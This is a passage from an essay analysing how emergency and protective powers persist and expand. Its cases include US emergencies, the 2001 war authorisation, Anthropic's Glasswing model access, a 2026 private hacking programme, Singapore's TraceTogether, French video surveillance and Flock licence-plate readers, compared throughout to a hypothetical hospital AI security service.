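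Diamond adds that in one year of his second term Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders outside the sanctions statute as any predecessor did in a whole presidency. Diamond's employer, an environmental law centre, compiled the figures by searching presidential orders for the word "emergency", a crude method that he thinks misses some. The figures measure how often presidents invoke emergency powers, not how long they keep them, but they suggest that presidents have learned how useful a declaration is.

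Judges could in principle end an emergency when Congress can't, but they often leave it to politicians to decide whether an emergency exists. They are more willing to rule on whether a particular measure goes beyond the statute behind it. Courts struck down President Biden's cancellation of student debt on those grounds, and later the tariffs. Such rulings do limit emergency powers, but they block only a particular use and leave the emergency in force.

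### Powers that governments gave up

Governments also give up many of their emergency powers. According to the economics website Econlib, which accepts the ratchet effect, much of the wartime expansion of American government was reversed after the wars. Most federal price controls were gone by the end of 1946, but New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War, outlasted it by decades. Higgs's theory explains this difference fairly well. General price controls caused shortages that every shopper could see. Rent control gives sitting tenants a benefit they would notice losing, while much of the burden falls on landlords and people still looking for a flat.

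The draft lasted longer than price controls, but it ended too. Higgs says that attitudes to it began to change with the Vietnam War, and Congress let the power to conscript lapse in 1973. Conscripts lost a few years of their lives and some were killed, so the burden was always visible, yet people accepted it for a long time. It seems that a visible burden is not enough to end a power, since the draft ended only when many people had stopped believing in the war.

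The financial rescue of 2008 and 2009 turned out differently from what Higgs feared. He quoted a newspaper report from May 2009 that many of the emergency measures were "developing an air of permanence". By then the government had restructured two car companies and taken stakes in nearly 600 banks. But the Treasury sold its last shares in General Motors in 2013. According to the same report, some big banks were already trying to repay their rescue money. That may help explain the outcome, because an iron triangle needs beneficiaries who want the programme to continue.

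The Covid-19 emergency lasted from 13 March 2020 to 10 April 2023. Of the 33 ended emergencies on the Brennan Center list, it is the only one that Congress ended, and a simple majority was enough because President Biden signed the resolution. Its costs and restrictions had affected nearly everyone, and most people could tell that the worst was over. The swine flu emergency of 2009 seems to have lapsed without anyone renewing or revoking it. Even when an emergency has a natural end, the government can use emergency powers for other purposes while it lasts. The Covid-19 emergency was the legal basis for a debt cancellation worth more than $400 billion, which the Supreme Court struck down.

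Sanctions emergencies are also easier to end when they have a clear end point. Presidents ended the emergencies over South Africa in 1991, the Yugoslav wars in 2003 and Liberia in 2015, after governments had fallen or changed course. The emergencies over weapons proliferation, terrorism, international crime and cyber attacks all continue, and it is hard to imagine when any of those threats would be over. But there are exceptions on both sides. Two equally open-ended emergencies from 2020, over electricity grid equipment and critical minerals, seem not to have been renewed after the presidency changed hands.

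Whether an emergency power lasts may depend more on a change of president than on the state of the threat. On 15 January 2021 President Trump renewed the emergency he had declared at the southern border, and five days later President Biden ended it. On 14 January 2025 Biden renewed an emergency over violence in the West Bank, and six days later Trump ended it. Little can have changed at the border or in the West Bank in less than a week, but the decision had passed to a president who had no use for the power. A new president can also revive an emergency. In 2025 Trump declared new emergencies over the International Criminal Court and at the border, after Biden had ended the earlier ones in 2021.

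This counts in favour of Posner and Vermeule, because powers do end when somebody with the authority to end them wants to. But if an emergency ends mainly when an opponent replaces the leader responsible for it, a power that both sides find useful may never end, even if the danger passes. The emergency declared three days after the September 11 attacks has now continued under four presidents from two parties.

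### How far the record applies to AI services

Nothing in this record concerns AI services directly, so any lesson for them is an analogy, and parts of that analogy are weak. The clearest mechanism behind long-lived American emergencies is the need to overcome a veto to end them. A hospital board faces no veto and can withdraw its security service's powers by the same kind of vote that granted them. The mechanism applies when a public authority runs a protective service under emergency law, because the service's mandate may then last as long as the declaration does.

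Higgs's mechanism carries over better, though with different people in the triangle. A security service has no generals to retire and needs far fewer staff than a wartime agency. But the company that sells it wants to keep the contract, the head of security has built a department around it, and the board members who approved it want their decision to prove right. Staff whose email the service reads take the place of the wider public, since each loses a little and few will campaign against it.

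A defensive AI service is probably less likely to be cut back after an emergency if it is cheap. In Higgs's account, governments face pressure to cut back after a crisis because their measures have placed heavy burdens on the public. An army that takes 40 percent of national income has to shrink even if its generals object, but a service that costs a hospital a million dollars a year can continue because nobody discusses ending it.

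On the other hand, software is much easier to inspect than an emergency agency. The hospital's service can log every machine it disconnects without approval, and a reviewer can work out how often waiting for a technician would have let the infection spread. If waiting would never have done so in the past six months, anyone on the board can see that the case for keeping the power is weak. A president's renewal notice contains no comparable evidence. But the log is only useful if somebody outside the security department reads it and can act on it. Emergencies under the 1976 Act are easy to end, but 24 of the 47 in force are more than ten years old.

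A government after a war has it easier in one respect, because it saves money when it demobilises and stops paying soldiers. Going back to human approval costs the hospital money. If it cut the technician's night shift once the service no longer needed approval, it now has to hire and train somebody, and pay them to answer requests at three in the morning, in a year when nothing has gone wrong.

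## How new tasks, users and targets are added

If the hospital decides not to pay for a new night shift, its security service keeps running with its wider powers, and the people who run it can give it other work. They can read the original instruction more broadly, let other organisations use the service, or send it after the attackers on computers the hospital does not own. The best-documented example of a broad reading comes from war and does not involve AI. In 2026 an AI company gave new users access to a restricted security model, and the American government began preparing to send private companies after criminals.

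### Reading an old mandate more broadly

On 14 September 2001, the day President Bush declared a national emergency over the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force. It let the president use force against those he determined had "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, or had harboured the people responsible. The law named no group, but in practice it covered al-Qaeda, which had carried out the attacks, and the Taliban, who ruled Afghanistan and sheltered al-Qaeda. The White House had asked for broader authority, including power to pre-empt future terrorism by anyone, but Congress refused. Only one member across both chambers voted against the narrower text.

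Over the next fifteen years the executive branch applied this law to groups that had no part in the attacks, some of which did not exist in 2001. Under the law of war, a state that joins a war on one side becomes an enemy of the other, and the executive's lawyers reasoned that an armed group could join al-Qaeda's war in the same way. They called such groups "associated forces", a phrase that is not in the 2001 law. The Pentagon used it in 2004 to define whom the military could hold at Guantánamo Bay. The Obama administration defended a version of it in court from 2009, judges largely accepted it, and Congress wrote it into a law on detention in 2011. In 2012 Jeh Johnson, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, defined an associated force as an organised armed group that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and was fighting the United States or its coalition partners.

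In late 2016 the administration decided that the law covered the whole of al-Shabaab, a Somali group that emerged in the mid-2000s. Islamic State was a harder case, because al-Qaeda had publicly disowned it in February 2014 and the two were fighting each other in Syria. When the United States extended its bombing of Islamic State to Syria that September, the administration argued that the law had for years covered al-Qaeda in Iraq, from which Islamic State had grown, and that a quarrel between leaders did not cancel the authority to fight the group.

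Each of these steps has some merit. An authorisation that lapsed whenever an enemy split or changed its name would be useless. Islamic State was plainly dangerous, and Congress kept funding the war against it, which the administration took as approval. But the steps rely on different kinds of connection. One group is included because it fights alongside al-Qaeda, and another because it descends from a group that once did. A lawyer can defend each step and still arrive at a group with no connection to the September 11 attacks, which was the only connection Congress had asked for.

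In February 2015 President Obama asked Congress for a separate authorisation against Islamic State, to expire after three years. A vote on it would have been a fresh decision about the wider mandate, but Congress never passed one. The administration maintained that the 2001 law already covered the fighting, so legislators could avoid an awkward vote without stopping the war. In 2016 Nathan Smith, an army captain, asked a court to rule on whether the war was lawful, and the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the law covered Islamic State. Under the test for creep, the weakest points are who decided and for how long, because the branch that wanted the power also interpreted the law, and the law has no end date.

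A protective service's instructions can be stretched in the same way. Suppose the hospital tells its service to find machines infected in "the attack". A month later the same gang tries again, and staff count this as part of the attack. They then count an infection that uses code the gang sold to somebody else. After a year "the attack" means any malicious software, though the wording of the instruction hasn't changed. A service built on a general-purpose model will act on a technician's claim that a new case is part of the attack. The hospital has less excuse than Congress for letting this happen, because it could have named the malware at the start and can rewrite an instruction in an afternoon.

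### Letting in more users

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too useful to attackers for general release. The programme, Project Glasswing, was supposed to give defenders time to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also announced about 150 more partners, in over 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

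The next expansion was through products. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 21 August 2026) announced that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, was now in Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, and that other firms would build it into their own products.

| Stage | Who gained access | Main uses | Form of access |
|---|---|---|---|
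| April | About 50 partners | Scanning their own code for flaws | Direct use of the model |
| June | About 150 more organisations | Also writing patches and checking software before release | Direct use, after meeting security requirements |
| August | Businesses on Claude Enterprise plans | Scanning their own code and receiving suggested patches | Results only, through Claude Security |
| Announced in August for later | Customers of other security firms | Handling alerts, responding to incidents, repairing flaws | Results only, through those firms' products |
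| Announced in August for later | Defenders whom Anthropic has verified | Sorting and confirming reported flaws | Use of the model with safeguards |

Every new user is another place from which access can leak. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each organisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing control of its access, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one loses control in a given year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. With 200 it is about 18 percent, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100 percent. In June, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Careful vetting can't make growth on that scale safe, because even very reliable users become a risk in large enough numbers.

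This explains why, in the August design, users of the new products never give the model instructions. Each product runs the model in the background on a defined task and returns the result. A repair tool, for instance, lists suggested patches but offers no way to ask for a program that exploits the flaw. Claude Security scans only code that the customer owns, and a person has to approve each patch before anyone can apply it. The number of users therefore grew, but each new user got less access than the original partners had, whereas every change in the hospital expanded the service's mandate.

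The uses also grew. By June many partners had gone from finding flaws to writing patches, and Anthropic listed further possibilities, including simulated attacks and automated responses to threats. Unlike a scan, which reads code and produces a report, an automated response changes a system while people are relying on it. Neither announcement gives a fixed list of what partners may do, so an outsider can't tell whether writing patches needed a new permission or had always been allowed.

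Anthropic's best reply to a charge of creep is that it announced each stage and vetted the partners. I think the record supports this, or nearly does, on the number of users.

The August products followed a plan, already set out in the June announcement, to reach far more defenders. Anthropic also wrote in June that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for general release, and the August expansion depended on a new way of limiting what users receive, so pressure alone does not explain the expansion. The decision is also reversible, because the company runs the model and can cut a user off. The US government can intervene too. Anthropic has reported an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5.

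The reply is weaker on who decides. Anthropic consulted its partners, software maintainers and the government, but its announcements mention no outside body that had to agree, and the company charges for the scans. Vetting also becomes weaker at each stage. Glasswing partners had to meet security requirements, but the August announcement mentions no separate check on Enterprise customers, which leaves the product's design as the safeguard. Once other firms sell products that run on the model, one of them could widen a hospital's service with a software update. Anthropic and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended scope, but the partners help define that scope.

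Glasswing also has no natural end. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. When they do, the reason for restricting access will weaken, but defenders will need the model more. The growth in users so far isn't mandate creep, but the growth in uses is closer to it. It would become mandate creep if partners moved from repairing code to automated action on live systems without anyone reviewing the programme as a whole.

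### Going after the attackers

A hospital can block an intruder by acting only on its own network. Deleting stolen files from the intruder's server would mean breaking into somebody else's system, which is generally a crime in the United States under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. For years some companies have wanted permission to "hack back", or retaliate on their own initiative.

American policy moved some way towards them during 2026. In March, a presidential order told the Justice and Homeland Security departments to use companies' tools and threat intelligence to track and disrupt criminals, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. The administration's new cyber strategy had led to speculation that companies would do the hacking themselves. The national cyber director played this down, according to Briefly's *National cyber director doesn't envision industry doing offensive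 hacking*, a summary of a news report. The government wanted intelligence, information sharing and defensive responses from industry. On 12 August the president signed the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum that creates a programme for vetted companies to carry out operations against foreign criminal groups. The companies may secretly break into computers to collect information, and may disrupt or destroy systems and data.

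An operation would go roughly as follows. A company passes vetting and signs a contract with one of the two departments, which may require a bond of at least $1 million that the company forfeits if it breaks the contract. The company then uses threat information from private clients or public agencies to propose an operation. Two executive directors, one from each department, review the proposal, and the company can't act without their written approval and direction. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to count as a use of force under international law. If the company finds it has strayed outside the approved limits, for example onto a computer in the United States, it must stop, limit what it does with the data and report the mistake. Officials must review each company's place in the programme at least once a year.

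These rules are much stricter than a licence to hack back, as the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), and stricter than proposals to authorise defensive actions in advance. Wiley Rein compares the approval process with one that a 2018 memorandum set up for military cyber operations. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said the new memorandum creates no new legal authority, speaking on a panel reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Another panellist, Nick Leiserson, said the novelty is that companies, which have long supplied the government with tools, are now instructed to carry out the operations themselves.

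The absence of new authority offers limited reassurance, because the programme depends on a broad reading of existing authority. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement agencies. The memorandum describes the programme in almost the same words, which puts the companies' work under an exemption written for agencies. The office that now runs this hacking programme, the National Coordination Center, also had an earlier purpose. It comes from a January 2025 order on immigration enforcement, *Protecting the American People Against Invasion*.

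The limits on targets are looser than those on approval. A target must be a foreign group that commits "cyber-enabled crime" against Americans or American interests, but the memorandum does not define that term. Bailey told the panel that he could not rule out surveillance of foreign groups that try to influence American politics, though he hoped existing law would forbid it. A company that joined to fight ransomware could also be asked to attack a drug cartel. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to Mexican cartels, which use spyware and cryptocurrency and which the administration already treats as transnational criminal organisations.

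The memorandum excludes a group as a target only if the group is an institutional part of a foreign government or operates wholly under one's direction. Officials must presume that neither is true unless clear intelligence proves otherwise. CSIS reads this exclusion more broadly, as covering groups associated with a state. Under the text, a Russian gang that takes some orders from an intelligence service and steals for itself the rest of the time would be a permitted target. CSIS says such gangs are common, and sorting them from ordinary criminals can take months. The presumption avoids that delay but risks a clash with a foreign state. CSIS proposes a list of approved targets, which the 2001 authorisation of force lacked. The list would help because officials would have to add each new group by name.

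Jason Kikta, also on the panel, objected that the memorandum guards against targeting Americans by accident but not on purpose. That seems slightly unfair, because a separate clause requires a Justice Department review, and a court's permission where the law demands it, before any activity directed at an American. But the clause does not ban such activity.

The memorandum has no expiry date, so the programme will run until a president decides to end it. Even a national emergency lapses unless the president publishes a notice each year. The yearly review covers whether each company should stay in the programme, but nobody has to consider whether the programme itself should continue. The directors must report on the programme's status within 180 days, by 8 February 2027, and then every year, but the report goes to two White House officials and not to Congress.

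The memorandum also requires the National Coordination Center to use automation to streamline parts of the programme "wherever appropriate", within the law and the memorandum's other requirements. Software therefore can't replace the directors' written approval, but it could pick out targets and fill in the required standard templates, which would send more proposals to the same two directors. If each has 20 hours a week for reviews, they can spend two hours on each proposal when there are ten, but only three minutes when there are 400. Companies may automate their side too. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *License to Hack* that AI agents make an operation more likely to exceed its approved limits. The duty to stop applies once a company discovers the overreach, and by then an agent may have been inside the wrong network for some time.

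Leiserson expects tension between speed and control. The government wants to use companies because they are fast and numerous, but checking that they don't disrupt an investigation or an intelligence operation uses up the time they save. If the programme proves slow, its managers will have a reason to lighten the checks. The memorandum tells the directors to keep improving the procedures so that the programme runs effectively and efficiently, although only the president could remove the requirement for written approval.

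None of this could start without operating procedures, because the directors may not approve any operation that doesn't comply with them. The procedures were due within 60 days, by 11 October. *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Justice Department was still working on the rules in early September. Four days after the deadline, the administration was moving to staff the programme's leadership and had not settled how to pay companies or protect them, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). No public version of the procedures appears to have come out by early December. Some of the detail may never be public, because the workflow and the rules for choosing targets must conform to a classified annex.

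The programme may also struggle to attract the companies it wants. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of firms large enough to act at scale will accept such poorly defined legal and operational risks. The government cannot shield them from prosecution abroad. If he is right, the work will go mostly to smaller specialists. Some of them may come to depend on it, which would give them a strong incentive to propose more operations and lobby against ending the programme.

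## How protective data is put to new uses

Operators normally decide when a service gets a new task, but the data it gathers can be put to a new use without their decision if another organisation has the legal power to demand it. Suppose the hospital's security service records which computers exchange traffic, and when, to find infected machines. A detective investigating the theft of morphine from a ward hears about these records from a technician. An ordinary order to produce evidence covers them, as it covers almost everything the hospital holds, and they show that somebody was using the ward's computer at two in the morning. The crime is serious, and the hospital has no good reason to refuse. A few months later, a manager who suspects a nurse of falsifying timesheets asks for the same records and mentions that the police have already had them.

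Nobody changed a setting at any stage, so an auditor checking the service's permissions would find them as the board had left them. Covid-19 contact tracing is a good test of this sequence because governments facing the same disease in the same year used two quite different designs.

### TraceTogether and the police

Singapore launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020. It used Bluetooth, the short-range radio in phones, to record who had been near whom. Users registered with the government, whose server sent each phone temporary codes. Each code was an encrypted form of the user's identity, and only the government held the key. Phones that came near each other exchanged codes and stored the ones they received. When a user tested positive, the health ministry collected the stored codes and decrypted them to identify the people that user had been near, and contact tracers telephoned them.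 The government later handed out small tokens that worked the same way.

In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, a speech to Parliament, the minister in charge described the safeguards (Balakrishnan, 2021). The records included no locations and stayed encrypted on the phone or token, which deleted them after 25 days. The government had also published the app's code for anyone to inspect. A companion system, SafeEntry, logged visits to shops and other premises. Those check-ins went to a government server, which also deleted them after 25 days, according to a diagram from Smart Nation Singapore, the government's digital programme.

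In June 2020 the same minister had promised that the government would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing (Asia Law Network, *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?*). Several ministers gave similar assurances, according to an opposition speech published by the Workers' Party (2021). Sign-ups were slow at first. In November the government linked the next stage of reopening to a sign-up rate of at least 70 percent. The rate was around 50 percent in early December and reportedly reached 70 percent on 21 December (Singh, 2021, *Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*).

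Two weeks later, a member of Parliament asked whether the police could use the data. In *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, Tan (2021) answered for the home affairs ministry that the Criminal Procedure Code empowered the police to obtain any data, including TraceTogether data. Section 20 of the code lets them order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation. The next day, Balakrishnan told Parliament that he "had not thought of" the code when he gave his assurance. Malay Mail (2021) reported that the police had by then used TraceTogether data once, in a murder investigation.

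Some Singaporeans found this hard to believe, and the Workers' Party asked in its speech why nobody else in government had corrected the promise for months. But if the minister was telling the truth, a government that had worked hard on privacy still overlooked a general power that every police officer knew about. The operator of a protective service could easily make the same mistake, because a general power doesn't list the systems it covers.

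Balakrishnan argued that the police can obtain phone and bank records on the same terms, even where privacy laws protect them, and that no class of data should be out of reach when lives are at stake. In February he took full responsibility for the error but said it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work, according to TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021). His argument is strong for a single murder, but it is just as strong for any other data that might help solve one, so a government that accepts it can't promise to keep any data for one purpose.

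Three days after the minister's speech the government acknowledged its error and promised a law, in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Parliament took the bill in February under a procedure that allows all three readings in one sitting. The ministry's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) sets out its terms. Public bodies could use personal data from the tracing systems only for contact tracing, with an exception for seven categories of serious crime:

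- offences involving explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons
- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately inflicting life-threatening injuries
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody by someone likely to harm others
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault

These limits overrode every other law, including the Criminal Procedure Code. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to $20,000, four times the earlier maximum, or up to two years in prison. Once the pandemic was over, the government had to stop collecting the data and delete what it held.

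The law allowed seven more uses than the promise of June 2020, but it removed most of those allowed under the code, which had let the police demand the data for any criminal investigation. The law also does fairly well on the questions that separate creep from justified change, since Parliament decided in public and provided for an end. The creep had happened earlier, when more than three quarters of residents joined a system that allowed more uses than ministers had told them.

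Sign-ups kept rising after the disclosure, from 78 percent on 5 January to more than 80 percent by 1 February. The increase is not evidence that people didn't mind, because reopening had depended on signing up and people could collect a token without using it.

The duty to delete seems to have worked. The ministry's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) announced that both systems had closed and that all personal tracing data had been deleted by 1 February 2024, except data the police had taken for a murder case from May 2020. The police will keep that data indefinitely, because someone may challenge the conviction or sentence years from now.

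### The Apple and Google design

Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, announced a different design in April 2020, called exposure notification. Each phone makes a random key every day and derives a new code from it for each ten-minute period, or 144 a day. It broadcasts the current code over Bluetooth and stores the codes it receives from other phones for 14 days. Users don't register, and no server holds a list that links codes to names.

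A user who tests positive gets a confirmation number from the health authority and may then upload up to 14 daily keys. Every other phone regularly downloads the uploaded keys. It can use 14 keys to work out the 2,016 codes that the infected person's phone broadcast, and it compares them with the codes it has stored. If the matches suggest that the two phones were close together for long enough, the phone warns its owner.

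The more important difference between TraceTogether and exposure notification was who could read the contact records. Storage on phones is often cited as the difference, but TraceTogether also kept records there until a user tested positive. A detective with one TraceTogether phone and the government's key could get a list of the people the phone's owner had met. An exposure notification phone would give the detective only random codes. The keys uploaded by infected users might show that the phone had been near an infected person, but the detective would need the other phones to put names to the other codes.

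Exposure notification followed the principle that data never collected cannot be reused. A minister's promise can fail because the minister forgot a law, and a later parliament can amend a statute, but no court order can produce a list that nobody has made. The protection lasts only until someone starts to collect the data, which Apple and Google could have done by changing their design in a software update.

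A protective service can rarely go that far. The hospital needs traffic records to find infected machines, but it could delete the records after a week. Then neither a detective asking about last month's theft nor an investigator tracing an intruder who entered the network two months ago would find any records from that time.

### What the second design gave up

A contact tracer in Singapore could call a contact, ask about symptoms, arrange a test and check that the person stayed at home. Under exposure notification, the health authority doesn't know who received a warning, so it depends on the recipient to act. It also can't see that twenty warnings came from the same bar, which makes it harder to find the source of an outbreak.

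The loss of speed was probably smaller. Singapore's government credited TraceTogether and its other digital tools with cutting the average contact-tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half. An automatic warning can arrive soon after an infected person uploads the keys, even when tracers are busy.

The best evidence that the anonymous design still prevented infections comes from England and Wales, whose app used the Apple and Google system from September 2020. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that about 28 percent of the population used the app regularly. Using a model of the warnings it sent, they estimated that it averted about 284,000 cases by the end of 2020. A statistical comparison of areas with higher and lower use gave about 594,000. The estimates are uncertain, as the gap between them shows, but even the lower one is a substantial benefit.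 Singapore's figure measures how long tracing took and covers several tools at once, so comparing it with these estimates can't show how many more infections a central list would have prevented.

Apple and Google set the limits on exposure notification. They allowed only public health authorities' apps to use it and barred those apps from collecting location data. A government could build its own system, but iPhones restrict what ordinary apps can do with Bluetooth in the background. Britain's first app, which sent contact records to a central database, detected only about 4 percent of iPhones in a trial. The government abandoned it in June 2020 and switched to the companies' system. Apple refused France's request to lift the restriction, but France launched a centralised app anyway. In April 2021 the companies blocked an update to the app for England and Wales that would have asked infected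 users to share a list of places where they had checked in.

Limits on data rarely hold against several governments in the middle of an emergency. This one held because the companies that set it were not the ones under pressure to trace infections. It also meant that two companies, whose executives no voter could remove, overruled elected governments on a question of public health. A company with the power to refuse a government can also use that power to help it, and its business interests may favor doing so in the next emergency.

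### Video surveillance in France and Moscow

In the contact-tracing cases, the police put the data to a new use. AI can also give old data a new use by analysing it in a new way. French cities already had cameras when, in May 2023, Parliament passed a law for the Paris Olympics that allowed a trial of algorithmic video surveillance. The software analyses footage from large events and alerts staff to possible dangers, such as an abandoned bag or a surge in a crowd. The law ruled out facial recognition.

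The government was already trying to extend the trial when it ended in March 2025. The deputy Bouloux's written parliamentary question, *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*, gives the early dates, and later bills document what followed.

| Law or bill | End date of the trial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Olympics law, May 2023 | March 2025 | The trial ran and ended |
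| Transport security bill, 2025 | 2027 | The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 |
| Bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics | 31 December 2027 | This became the new end date |
| "Ripost" public order bill, 2026 | 31 December 2030, as the government proposed | Parliament passed the bill in July with a measure on algorithmic surveillance |

The Council's decision of April 2025 is a clear case of a court reversing an extension, though on narrow grounds. An amendment to a French bill must have some link to the bill's subject, and the Council found not even an indirect link between transport security and this trial, as a legal brief by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net (2025) explains. The Council did not rule on the technology, but its decision made the government reintroduce the extension in a relevant bill, which gave Parliament another chance to reject it.

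The Sénat, Parliament's upper house, reviewed the trial and found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, though it saw some reasons to continue. That is a fair judgment of one trial, but it is a dangerous rule for deciding on extensions, because a trial that never produces clear results can be extended forever. Parliament could have avoided this by saying in 2023 which results would end the trial.

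Supporters of the 2025 extension argued that time had run short before the Paris Games. One told the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that this showed first in video analysis. This is a good reason to start early, but a trial that ended in December 2027 would have stopped two years before the Winter Games that the bill was about. The committee rejected *Amendement N° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025), which would have ended the trial a year earlier.

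In 2026 the government proposed extending the trial from 2027 to 2030, and told the Assemblée nationale that its amendment strictly maintained the trial's purposes. Green deputies wanted to keep the 2027 date, and objected in their own amendment that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the system worked. In the record of the Sénat (2026) for 20 May, the title of the relevant article refers to both prolonging the trial and widening its scope. The government could still be right about the purposes, because the software can look for the same dangers in more places. Another proposal in the Assemblée nationale would have limited the trial to preventing terrorism and serious harm to people, while letting the software use footage from aircraft as well as from fixed cameras.

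The Constitutional Council upheld most of the RIPOST law on 14 August but struck down several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists algorithmic surveillance first among the adopted measures. The law began as a response to street disorder, but the interior ministry also used the bill to give intelligence services access to data from licence-plate readers, as Intelligence Online's *La loi RIPOST ouvre un accès à la surveillance des véhicules* (2026) reported in July.

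Moscow went much further. The city had begun using facial recognition on its street cameras before the pandemic, so its history doesn't quite fit the usual story of an emergency measure that spread. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online and arrested him in the metro days later, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had used facial recognition. Early in 2020 the mayor said that the system was also checking whether people obeyed quarantine. In 2022 news organisations reported that police were using metro cameras to find men wanted for military service.

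Moscow's authorities defend the cameras as a way to catch criminals and find missing people. They were using the cameras to pursue protesters before the pandemic provided a purpose that far more people would accept. The European Court ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression, but Russia had already left the European human rights system, so the judgment changed little.

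### Licence-plate readers in the United States

A licence-plate reader is a roadside camera that records each passing vehicle's plate, make and colour, with the time and place. Many American police departments use cameras from Flock Safety. The company's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* defends them as a way to find missing people, recover stolen cars and identify vehicles linked to violent crime, and notes that city councils usually vote to adopt them. Police have used the data for many other purposes, mostly without an emergency to justify them.

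Flock lets each police department share its data with others across the country. Stanley (2025) calls the result a nationwide system of surveillance without warrants in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Flock has also announced video clips and an AI search that accepts ordinary language, according to the ACLU of Maine. An officer can then look for a type of vehicle without knowing its plate. Police can therefore use footage recorded to find stolen cars for searches that nobody had thought of when the city bought the camera.

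In May 2025 it emerged that local officers were running national searches for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. ICE didn't need its own access because it could ask officers who had it. More than 2,300 police departments assist the agency, and their help can include sharing Flock data, according to Giaritelli (2026), in *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool*.

The best-known case came the same month, when the sheriff's office of Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who officers said had given herself an abortion. The search included states where abortion is legal. Sheriff Adam King said her family feared she would bleed to death, and that the search "was about her safety", according to Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. If so, this was a missing-person search, one of the uses Flock advertises. But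 police records that came out later in 2025 showed that deputies had opened a death investigation over the fetus and asked prosecutors about charging the woman. A single search can therefore serve both protective and punitive purposes.

Most of the new uses are more ordinary. The digital rights group EFF analysed millions of searches and the reasons officers entered for them. In Buford, Georgia, the police department of a school district with about 6,000 pupils ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether families lived in the district. These made up over half of the department's searches, and some covered more than 5,800 camera networks. Several departments listed job applications or background checks as the reason, and 26 agencies searched over noise complaints.

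The agencies that replied to questions mostly defended the searches. Buford's schools said they were highly sought after and had a continuing problem with residency fraud. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, said they were investigating parents suspected of giving false information, which may be a felony, and promised to record such searches more clearly. The chief in Davidson, North Carolina, said "Employment Background" was a poor choice of words for a search about a possible breach of a protective order. A typed reason is weak evidence of an officer's actual purpose, but without the logs, nobody outside the departments could have asked about these searches.

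EFF blames the lack of a warrant requirement, and in 2026 judges disagreed about whether the Constitution imposes one. In October, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, threw out evidence from a deputy's search. The deputy had looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate, and received a month of its movements, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill called this indiscriminate mass surveillance. In November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, declined to follow her ruling. He reasoned that a camera gives only a snapshot of a car on a public road, and that drivers there can't expect their movements to be private.

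The disagreement is over whether a court should look at one sighting or at all the sightings that a search returns. Hill seems to have the stronger argument, because the deputy did not ask where the car was at just one moment. The Supreme Court recently held in *Chatrie v. United States* that collecting a phone's location history counts as a search, which supports Hill's view, as the Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* argues. But Lewis has support from another federal court, which upheld the network in Norfolk, Virginia, in January. Parsi's *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment* criticises that ruling. Flock says most courts agree with the company and expects Hill's ruling to be overturned on appeal.

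Lewis also held that a court should judge Flock's system by what it does now, without guessing what it might do later. The rule is sensible for judges, but a court that follows it will judge each expansion only after it has happened, so somebody else has to consider where a series of expansions is heading. Legislatures could do so, and at least 28 states have laws on plate readers, according to a count relayed in State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State* (2026).

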